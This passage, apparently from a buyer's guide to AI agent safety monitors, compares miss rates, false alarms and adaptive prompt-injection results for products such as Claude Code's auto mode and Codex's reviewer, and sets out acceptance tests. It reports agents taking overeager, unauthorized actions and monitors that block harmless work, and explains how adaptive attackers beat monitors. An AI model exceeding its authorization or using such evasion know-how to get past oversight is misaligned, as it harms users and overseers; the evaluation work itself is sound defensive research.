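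A limit on tries per scenario also doesn't account for what the attacker learned elsewhere. Kurakin and colleagues first collected attack strategies by practising on an older Gemini model, and those tries don't count towards the 320. In another comparison, the attacker started with no stored strategies against Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood all 150 tries in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started afresh in each one, but in only 5% when the attacker could reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios.

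### Success over repeated attempts

If a single attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula used for the chance of a false alarm in a session.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan that can be used to test this formula. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5.

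| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true average across scenarios is about 50%, because extra attempts don't help in the scenarios that never break.

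*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for differences between cases by giving each its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitted to Gray Swan's first two figures, such a curve predicts about 86% for 100 attempts. This is closer to the actual 63% but still far too high, so a buyer who cares about 100 attempts should ask for a test with that many.

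Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions. Five of the defences they tested had not failed completely after 250 attacks, but all five did when the researchers continued, after between about 390 and 2,770 attacks. Each failure came abruptly after a long run of scores near zero, so the early results gave little warning. The test didn't involve tool calls. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

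Safeguards can also help less when attackers try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of single adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of 70%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 97% without the safeguards and 65% with them, a reduction of only a third.

Measurements on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, also show a modest benefit from safeguards after many attempts. For an agent working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. A buyer therefore needs the result for the kind of agent it plans to run.

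US government testers also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases. NIST, the US standards agency, concluded from this work that evaluations need to be adaptive and that testing several attempts may be more realistic.

### What an adaptive result must state

Two adaptive results are comparable only if the attackers had similar advantages. A report needs to state at least the following:

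| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows and sees | The attacker may see the monitor's internals, its scores, or only whether the attack worked. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to one attacker fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker could read its reasoning. |
| Attempts allowed | The report should give results at several budgets and describe any practice beforehand. |
| Time or money spent | Fifty tries by an expert may cost more than thousands by a script. |
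| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first success, at a fixed number of tries or when the testers lose patience can give different results. |
| False positive rate at the tested operating point | A monitor can resist almost any attack by blocking nearly everything. |

Under the rules in *Fair ASR* (2026), a jailbreak attack stops at its first success or when the budget runs out, and every response from the target counts as one call, even if the attacker requests several at once. This produces a curve of the success rate at each budget. A single success rate does not show this because, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes, it counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget.

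A report should also define what counts as success when an attack is tried several times. Most tests require only one attempt to succeed, but *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies how reliably jailbreaks work, counts a case only if every attempt succeeds. For an attack that works half the time, ten independent attempts would give a success rate of 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second.

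*TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success by dividing the average effort per case by the success rate. Suppose an attacker spends an average of 40 tries per scenario on an unmonitored agent and succeeds in 80% of scenarios, which works out to 50 tries per success. If the monitor raises the average to 120 tries and lowers the success rate to 60%, each success takes 200 tries, four times as many. This measure is useful for expressing what a monitor adds, provided both tests use the same attacker and the same limit.

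The false positive rate is easy to overlook because testers usually measure it separately. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether an agent's tool calls come from the user's request or from outside content. Its developers tested it on 61 AgentDojo scenarios with 200 tries each, then extended part of the test to 500 tries. Attacks succeeded much less often against AttriGuard than against the other defences they tested. But the developers chose a setting with a stronger safety margin for this test, so a buyer also needs the false positive rate at that setting.

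*AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same attacks and explicitly leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns, which makes a ranking easy to reproduce. In an adaptive test, each defence faces attacks tailored to it, so a fair comparison instead needs the same attacker, with the same access and budget.

### Why a failed search proves little

An attacker may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker is weak. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a way of training models to resist injections. They tried to test it with an adaptive attack program called PISmith, but in most configurations the program never scored above zero, so it had no partial successes to learn from and couldn't improve. The researchers write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they claim robustness only against fixed attacks.

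Their caution is justified. When He and colleagues ran PISmith against undefended Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 25% of cases, while another adaptive method succeeded in 57.5%. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human attackers on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them within 800 tries, but people broke all 29. About nine scenarios would have looked secure if tested with the search alone. The people had an advantage, though, because sometimes hundreds of them worked on the same scenario.

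As with fixed attacks, an attacker's failure is more informative if the same attacker, with the same budget, succeeds when the monitor is off. Even then, the monitor may fail against a better attacker. Willison (2026) describes an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by the public, but says this doesn't guarantee it would withstand someone with a more sophisticated approach.

A perfect score can also come from the way a test defines success. The test by Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter blocked any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions. But the scoring program also detected leaks by looking for exact pieces of that text, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Both the filter and the scoring program could have missed a response that revealed a secret in an altered form.

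Some recent results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the success rate on similar scenarios with similar attackers could still be as high as about 2%. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

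### Attackers with limited retries

Vendors can fairly object that few real attackers get 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes, which also matters to buyers. Auto mode and Codex both intervene after repeated denials, and a provider can ban an account that keeps attacking its product. These limits can be valuable against a user trying to misuse the agent, since every failed attempt risks exposure.

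They are much weaker against prompt injection, where the attacker usually isn't the account holder. If someone plants instructions on a web page, the agent that reads them belongs to an innocent customer, and banning that customer wouldn't stop the attacker. A limit on denials counts only actions that the monitor blocks, so if the model ignores a planted instruction, the attacker can revise the page and try again without using up the limit.

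An attacker can also practise away from the real target, since anyone can subscribe to a commercial coding agent or run an openly released detector on their own computer as often as they like. The attack may then need only one try against the real target. Even without practice, the median of 21 to 46 tries against the four detectors guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro is few enough to spread over a handful of accounts.

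Practice helps attackers less if they can't copy the customer's private rules, documents and tools, so an attack that works during practice may still fail against the customer's system. A vendor that relies on retry limits can measure this effect by letting testers practise freely on a standard copy of the product, then giving them only a few tries at a customer's configuration with the limits switched on.

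## Deciding which measures indicate real protection

Claude Code's auto mode has five published miss rates. Anthropic reported 5.7% and 17% in March 2026, Ji and colleagues reported 81% in April, and Anthropic reported 7% and 11% in August. All five can be right, because each test used a different set of dangerous actions. A buyer has to decide which of them, if any, indicates how much harm the monitor will prevent.

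### Five miss rates for one product

| Miss rate | Dangerous actions in the test | Published | Classifier version | Reasonable guide to | Poor guide to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | March 2026 | Running on Sonnet 4.6 | Attempts to send secrets or code outside the company | Deletions, deployments and other overreach |
| 7% | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | August 2026 | Improved after a first round of attacks; model not stated | Attacks built to find the classifier's weak points | The miss rate in ordinary use |
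| 11% | 1,053 planted commands | August 2026 | Not stated | Commands that are plainly dangerous | Actions the user may or may not have authorized |
| 17% | 52 real overeager actions | March 2026 | Running on Sonnet 4.6 | Overreach that Anthropic's staff noticed | Overreach that nobody noticed |
| 81% | 142 actions by an agent with ambiguous requests, 51 of which skipped review | April 2026 | Running on Sonnet 4.6 | Vague requests in a workspace where a file edit can do damage | A typical customer's miss rate |

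The classifier's miss rate on one collection of attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes, which suggests that the classifier improved. The drop from 17% in March to 7% in August isn't evidence of improvement, because the test cases changed too.

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a miss. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short account of the campaign behind the 7% figure, raises the question of whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. If the monitor waits, a test that requires the earlier block would record a miss where a test that accepts the later one would record a success.

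A customer's miss rate is the average of the miss rates for different kinds of dangerous action, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 20% of a company's dangerous actions are data leaks, 30% are plainly dangerous commands and 50% are overreach like the 52 real cases. The published rates would then give an overall miss rate of 0.2 × 5.7% + 0.3 × 11% + 0.5 × 17%, or about 13%. If a fifth of the overreach instead resembled the actions in the April stress test, the overall rate would be about 19%. Those actions would make up only a tenth of the total but more than 40% of the misses. Few companies know their own mix this well, so they can't use one of the five figures as an estimate.

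### What people would have caught

Whether an 11% miss rate is good depends on the alternative. For many users, the alternative is to approve each action themselves, and they seem to do this badly. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

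Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode's classifier.

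| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier disagreed on 806 commands, and the classifier was right on 800 of them, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The table also suggests that having a person check the commands that the classifier allows would add little. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because the allowed commands were less alarming to people too. Stopping every command that the classifier blocked or a tester refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

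However, the setting was artificial, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. An engineer changing a live database may read prompts far more carefully than they did.

The experiment measured only recall. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many harmless prompts in the same sessions the testers refused or the classifier would have blocked.

Willison, an independent software developer and writer, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. Even that is a large improvement for users who have no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks off.

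### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

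At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This is the closest published evidence to what a buyer wants to know, because it measures harm in real work. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been working on less sensitive projects or using newer models. Either could lower the harm rate even if the monitor had no effect. Accounts that share their data may also differ from those of companies with confidential code. The grading model could have misjudged what users wanted, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with its grades.

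A bigger problem is how Anthropic selected the sessions. The two percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run longer and do more, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include 63 seriously harmful ones with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Auto mode's advantage would disappear if the pipeline flagged its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manually approved ones. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions less often than manually approved ones, the advantage would be larger than reported.

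Anthropic could now make a better comparison. On 14 August it made auto mode the default on some subscription plans but not for Enterprise customers. It could compare harm across all sessions before and after that date, using the Enterprise customers to account for other changes, such as new models. Users who accept a default didn't choose auto mode the way early adopters did.

### Comparing outcomes with the monitor on and off

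A test can avoid the problem of self-selection by giving the same tasks to the same agent with and without the monitor. Counting the harm in each case also accounts for what a miss rate leaves out, such as actions that skip review and agents that work around a block. *StepGuard* (2026) separates such live tests from static ones, in which a monitor only judges recorded actions. In its live tests, the agent stays the same and only the monitor changes.

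The comparison should also count tasks that the monitor made worse. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared each of 300 runs with the same agent's behaviour without the monitor, and classed the monitor's effect as beneficial, neutral or adverse. In 55 of the runs, the agent failed to finish harmless work that it could have done safely, often because it gave up after the monitor blocked it.

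*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains and losses separately. Without a monitor, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 of 580 office and customer service tasks. With one, it passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed and failed two it had passed. Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a necessary tool call, so the result doesn't measure protection from danger. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the monitor and the judge, so the monitor may have steered the agent towards answers that the judge happened to prefer.

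### Exposing monitors that block by appearance

A monitor can reduce harm just by blocking anything that looks unusual. Evaluators can detect this with safe twins, which are harmless test cases that each match a dangerous one in everything except what makes it dangerous. A monitor that judges by appearance will treat the two alike.

Willison describes an attack that would be hard to judge by appearance, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, but the download program steals data. Wu and colleagues built their October 2026 test of Caper around similar cases, in which a tool does the requested job but also destroys a protected file. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a twin with the same request, files and command, in which the tool does only the requested job, so blocking a twin's command is always a false alarm.

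| Who approves commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks where the harmful command was blocked | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | – | – |
| Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Caper's model, reading only the session | 17.6% | Not given | 61.8% |
| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | Not given | 61.8% |
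| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The approver that predicts what a command will do allowed the least harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so a company using it would have much of its ordinary work blocked. Caper, which observes a command's real effects in a trial run, allowed slightly more harm but blocked only one of 102 safe twins.

In another version of the experiment, Caper's model saw only the command. It blocked all 50 twins whose command was `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only three of the 52 whose command was `make go`. All of the tools were harmless, so the model was reacting to how they were packaged. In a test made up only of dangerous tasks, the blocks on scripts and compiled programs would have counted as successes.

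The number of commands a monitor blocks is a poor measure of protection. In this test, TS-Guard, a tool-call monitor from *ToolSafe* (2026), blocked 38.9% of all the commands it reviewed but rarely the harmful one, and more tasks ended in harm than with no monitor. Wu and colleagues don't explain the increase, but TS-Guard may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

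Auto mode blocked the harmful command in four dangerous tasks but also blocked four harmless twins, so it showed no ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. Its classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A Claude model might do somewhat better, but it couldn't see the hidden code either.

The table also shows how comparing results with a monitor on and off can mislead. Harm occurred in nine fewer tasks with auto mode than with no approval (about nine percentage points), but auto mode blocked the harmful command in only four. The auto mode runs used Claude Code and the runs without approval used a different agent program, which could account for the difference.

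The comparison between Caper and no approval is fairer, because both ran in the same agent program. On SABER, the benchmark that covers a wider range of harms, Caper cut the share of tasks ending in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. A buyer needs both figures to decide whether the protection is worth the lost work.

These twins differ only in hidden code, so they test whether a monitor has the information it needs, not whether it can tell if the user permitted an action. Testing that requires twins with the same command but different user instructions, as in Ray's pairs of cases. For the deleted branches, the user could ask to delete branches on the shared server in one case and only local branches in its twin. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once and included no attacker who adapts to the monitor.

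### Whether test scores predict later incidents

A measure has predictive validity if it supports claims about what will happen later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, applies this concept to AI safety tests. The direct way to check a monitor's score for predictive validity would be to follow many deployed monitors and see whether those with better scores had fewer incidents. No published study appears to have done this.

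Recent research gives good reasons to doubt that benchmark scores are strongly linked to real protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that benchmark developers often assume, without justifying it, that their scores are related to real harm. Developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often didn't know how anyone was using their work. The interviewees in industry needed safety evaluations for important decisions but didn't use published benchmarks for those decisions.

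The closest study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tests models rather than monitors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often the newer model misbehaved, then compared this with its behaviour after release.

When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, this replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. If the same holds for monitors, testing on a buyer's ordinary traffic would predict everyday error rates better than testing on hard cases.

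The replay predicted exact rates less well. For a behaviour called calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For the newest model in the study, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences could matter even more for agents, whose actions depend on the files and services around them.

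### Ranking the measures

Without a study linking monitors' scores to later incidents, any ranking of measures rests on argument and indirect evidence. This one puts the measures closest to real harm first:

| Rank | Measure | Evidence for its place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful outcomes with the monitor on and off | TS-Guard blocked many commands, but harm rose | Needs many cases and an otherwise identical setup |
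| 2 | Adaptive attack success at a stated budget | The detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but an adaptive search broke 71% of scenarios | Depends on the attacker's skill |
| 3 | Recall on held-out attack families | Two detectors with near-perfect AUCs caught 98.9% and 0% of attacks from an unfamiliar source | The next new attack may be different again |
| 4 | Recall at a fixed false positive rate | It describes a setting that an operator could use | Can change greatly with the test set |
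| 5 | AUC | A monitor with an AUC of 0.922 caught nothing at a strict threshold | Covers thresholds that nobody would use |
| 6 | Accuracy | A monitor that never flags anything can score 98% | Depends mostly on how rare dangerous actions are |

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate. Claude assessed its own conversations for misuse and, at a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 78% of the potentially harmful ones and 94% of the high-priority ones. But a stronger classifier decided which conversations were harmful, so these figures measure agreement with that classifier.

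Recall at a fixed false positive rate ranks below the first three measures because it may not carry over to other data. In *ToolSafe*, GPT-4o caught 96% of harmful tool calls on one test set and 60% on another. The paper doesn't fix the false positive rate, so some of the drop could come from a change in how readily the model flagged calls overall.

Accuracy should rank last as a measure of protection, even when dangerous actions are common. *OSGuard* (2026) tests monitors that classify an agent's actions on a computer as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Two of them had accuracies of 58% and 60.2%, but the first was less likely to label an action unsafe. A buyer who compared only their accuracies would have missed this difference, which matters most for protection.

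The order of the second and third measures depends on which risk worries the buyer most. Adaptive attacks matter most to a company whose agents read web pages or email from strangers. If the main danger is an overeager agent on an internal network, no attacker is revising attacks to get past the monitor, so it is more useful to test the monitor on new kinds of honest mistakes.

Outcomes are also hard to measure in practice because the worst ones are rare. Tang and colleagues found the most severe class of damage in about one coding session in 1,900. A company would need about 88,000 sessions with a monitor and 88,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the monitor had halved this rate. Large developers may have that much traffic, but most buyers would have to rely on planted scenarios and the measures lower in the table.

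Outcome figures don't show why harm was low. In one test in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a Llama 3.1 agent attempted a violation in 82% of runs, but only 41% of runs had a harmful effect because controls outside the model stopped the other attempts. If the agent could reach the same result through a route without those controls, the share of harmful runs could double. Recording attempts alongside outcomes shows how much of the safety depends on the monitor and how much on the agent's own restraint.

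## Setting purchase requirements and running an acceptance test

Few buyers have enough traffic to measure rare harm directly. They can instead ask each vendor for the same figures, check those figures in a trial on their own agents, and write the results into the contract.

### A one-page reporting sheet

The middle column of this sheet lists what a vendor should state. The right-hand column gives that information for Lakera's beta detector for dangerous tool calls, based on Lakera's public documentation.

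| Item | What the vendor should state | Lakera's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release number, underlying model, instructions and settings | Beta, with no version number |
| Threats covered | Each kind of dangerous action, and known exclusions | Data leaks, widened access or privileges, destruction of systems |
| Coverage | Share of all calls, and of dangerous calls, that reach the monitor | Blank |
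| Operating point | Threshold used in the tests | "Conservative", with no threshold given |
| False alarms per thousand tool calls | The count, the number of calls, and who labelled them | Blank; customers "typically" see a false positive rate below 0.5%, but possibly with other detectors |
| Miss rate for each attack family | Misses and cases, as counts | Blank |
| Held-out attack families | The same, for families kept from the developers | Blank |
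| Adaptive attacks | Success rate, with the attacker's access and number of tries | Blank |
| Calls the monitor can't process | How many time out or are too long, and whether they go ahead | Blank |
| Tester | Who ran the tests and who paid | Blank |

Seven of the ten answers are blank. Lakera may have measured some of these without publishing the results, so a buyer should send the company the sheet before drawing conclusions. A sheet for OpenAI's Auto-review would have fewer blanks, although Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes and no success rate for adaptive attacks.

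The buyer has to supply part of the coverage figure for Lakera's detector, because the detector checks only the tool calls that the buyer's software sends to it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, the detector never receives that tool's calls. The software also has to send the conversation and the definitions of the agent's tools, and Lakera warns that leaving out the definitions may make the detector less accurate.

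The version entry should include more than the model's name. In *Your Agent Changed Under the Model Name*, the newsletter writer highlearningrate (2026) advises recording the instructions, reasoning effort, tool rules and review policy with every evaluation. Two customers with the same release may have different monitors. In Codex, for example, a company can replace part of the reviewer's policy with its own, and individual users can also write a policy, although the company's takes precedence.

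Calls that a monitor can't process are easy to overlook. According to *Persona Guardrail*, the system that runs Uber's guardrail rejects 2.1% of production prompts because they are too long. That is more than the share of interactions the guardrail reportedly gets wrong in either direction. If a monitor lets overlong inputs through, an attacker can get past it by adding text. If it blocks them, the customer may see more interruptions than the false positive rate suggests.

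Buyers should accept "not measured" as an answer on the sheet, because it is more useful than a percentage without the underlying count. But a buyer has little reason to try a product if the vendor can't give both its false positive rate and its miss rate at the same setting. A company whose agents read email or web pages should also insist on the result for adaptive attacks.

### Running the monitor in shadow mode

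In shadow mode, the monitor evaluates live calls without blocking any, so the buyer's existing safeguards have to stay on during the trial. Lakera calls this Detect mode, and customers can later switch to enforcement without changing their code.

Before the test starts, the buyer fixes the monitor's version and settings and decides how many errors to accept. It then samples calls from many sessions, teams and days, because it learns much less from a hundred similar calls in one software deployment than from a hundred calls from different jobs.

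Reviewers can measure false alarms by labeling only the calls the monitor flags, because nearly all calls are harmless. Suppose the monitor flags 15 of 3,000 calls and the reviewers decide that three of the 15 were dangerous. The other 12 are false alarms, so the false positive rate is 12 ÷ 2,997, or 0.4%. A few unnoticed dangerous calls among the other 2,985 would barely change that rate. If the agents made 6,000 calls in the same period and the monitor checked only those 3,000, it raised two false alarms for every thousand calls the agents made.

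Reviewers should label each flagged call before they read the monitor's explanation. Lakera's detector attaches a written reason to every flag, and a persuasive reason could lead reviewers to accept a false alarm as correct. They should also ask the person who instructed the agent about the call, preferably the same day.

### How many harmless calls and planted cases to test

By the rule of three, if a monitor raises no false alarms in about 600 harmless calls, the result supports a false positive rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. To test for misses, the buyer plants dangerous cases. If the monitor catches all 29 of 29 planted cases, the result supports a miss rate below 10%, also with 95% confidence.

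A test that allows some errors needs a larger sample. To allow *c* errors and still support a rate below *p*, the buyer needs the smallest *n* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *c*

The left side is the chance of seeing *c* errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly *p*. The results, with the numbers of harmless calls rounded up, are:

| Errors allowed | Harmless calls, for a false positive rate below 0.5% | Harmless calls, for a rate below 0.1% | Planted cases, for a miss rate below 10% |
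|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 | 29 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 | 61 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 7,760 | 76 |

The test in the top row is the cheapest, but it rejects many monitors that meet the requirement. The next table gives the chance that a monitor passes when the limits are 0.5% for false alarms and 10% for misses.

| Monitor's true rate | Passes with no errors allowed | Passes with three allowed |
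|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 55% | 93% |
| False positive rate of 0.4% | 9% | 13% |
| Miss rate of 2% | 56% | 93% |
| Miss rate of 5% | 23% | 47% |

A buyer that can run 1,550 harmless calls and 76 planted cases should therefore choose the bottom row. Even then, a monitor needs true error rates well below the limits to have a good chance of passing. A vendor that expects a false positive rate of 0.4% should not agree to a test with a limit of 0.5% unless the sample is much larger.

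These figures assume that the calls are independent and resemble the buyer's future traffic. If agents start doing a new kind of work after the trial, such as handling payments, the buyer needs new samples from that work.

### Planting dangerous cases and safe twins

A buyer's best sources of planted cases are its own incidents and near misses, and the actions it most fears. A hospital might plant an attempt to send patient records to an outside address, and a software company might plant an attempt to delete a live database. The test system has to intercept these actions before they run, or direct them at a copy of the real system.

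In some test cases, the agent should get a whole task and choose its own tools. If it does the damage through a tool the monitor doesn't review, the case counts as a miss.

Each planted case needs a safe twin, to expose a monitor that blocks anything alarming. For example, a user asks only for the status of an order, and the agent sends the customer database to an outside auditor. In the twin, the user asks the agent to send the database to that auditor, and the agent makes exactly the same call.

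The buyer should report the twins separately from ordinary traffic because they are much harder to classify. Blocking three of 76 twins, or about 4%, might be tolerable, but blocking the same share of ordinary calls would make most agents unusable.

The buyer needs 29 or 76 cases for each attack family it wants to check. If a test instead used about 75 cases in total, 15 from each of five families, and allowed three misses, a monitor could miss three of the 15 data leaks, catch everything else and still pass. But testing every family separately makes a perfect score harder to get. A monitor that misses 2% of the attacks in every family has only a 5% chance of catching all 29 cases in each of five families. With 76 cases and three misses allowed in each family, its chance of passing all five is 71%.

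That test needs 380 planted cases, which only a large buyer is likely to prepare. A smaller buyer can limit the test to the one or two families that would harm it most.

### When the monitor makes errors

A monitor can fail the test even if the result doesn't show that it exceeds the limit. For a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, one to six false alarms in 600 harmless calls would be inconclusive. Seven or more would be good evidence that the true rate is above the limit. The same counts apply to misses in a test with 29 planted cases and a miss-rate limit of 10%.

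After an inconclusive result, the sound way to continue is to run a larger test on new calls. If the buyer instead adds calls to the same test and moves down a row in the table after each error, up to the fourth row, a monitor with a true false positive rate of 0.5% will pass about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

The buyer should first find out why the errors occurred. Several false alarms may have one cause, such as a rule that mistakes a routine backup for a data leak, and the vendor may be able to correct it. The retest must then use calls that played no part in the correction. *Persona Guardrail* separates the examples that prompt a change from those that test it, and keeps near-duplicates and variants of one attack in the same group. Otherwise, a vendor could fix one example and get credit for catching a near-copy of it.

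If tuning changes the threshold, the buyer has to repeat both parts of the test.

Some misses call for tighter permissions rather than more tuning. If the monitor allows an agent to delete the customer database, removing the agent's access protects the database better. Likewise, when too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises Codex customers to adjust the sandbox first, for example with a rule that allows one specific test command. It warns against broad rules, such as allowing every Python command.

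Shadow mode can't show how agents respond to being blocked. An agent that would have stopped or changed course after one block carries on, and may set off several more alarms. Uber therefore follows shadow mode with a limited rollout in which it enforces the new policy and keeps the old one ready to restore. A buyer could do the same with one team and count how many interrupted tasks the agents still finish.

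### What happened to Codex's reviewer in July 2026

An acceptance test applies to one version of a monitor, and the next version can be worse. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program with new instructions for the Auto-review agent, named Guardian in Codex's code. On 13 July, OpenAI restored the old policy, request format and tool behaviour in version 0.144.2 after "rolling back a prompting regression", according to its release note.

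The software blogger Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that the new instructions caused false alarms, with the reviewer treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, package publishing as a supply-chain attack and routine password changes as credential theft. Vaughan is the only source for this claim. OpenAI's note confirms the rollback, but neither it nor highlearningrate's account of the same release mentions false alarms. Most of the user complaints Vaughan collects are about a different safeguard, which screens conversations for signs of hacking, so they aren't evidence about Auto-review.

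Whatever the regression was, a company that had tested Auto-review in June could not have relied on those results between 9 and 13 July, and could not have told from the product's name that anything had changed. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) also reports that on 5 August, in version 0.146.1, OpenAI changed the reviewer's default settings for models with strong hacking abilities.

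Repeating the full trial for every release would be impractical. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements, lists nine command-line releases in the 23 days to 18 November. The last, version 0.170.0, included three changes to Guardian. One affected how much of a program's output the reviewer can read, and another reused the reviewer's history. A customer who read only the release's highlights would have missed all three changes, which OpenAI listed in the detailed changelog. The highlights included a fix for a bug that caused agents' subtasks to lose their sandbox restrictions, which could affect coverage.

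A buyer can manage this with two levels of testing. It runs an automated check on every release, using a fixed set of planted cases, safe twins and routine calls. This set can be small because it is meant to find systematic errors. If a new version flags every upload to a private repository, a single such upload in the set will reveal the error.

The buyer needs to repeat the full trial only when the vendor changes the monitor's model, instructions, inputs or threshold, or changes which calls skip review. To save work, the buyer can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and have reviewers read only the calls where the two versions disagree, which might be 12 of 5,000. The buyer still needs new planted cases, because both versions may miss the same attack.

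### What to put in the contract

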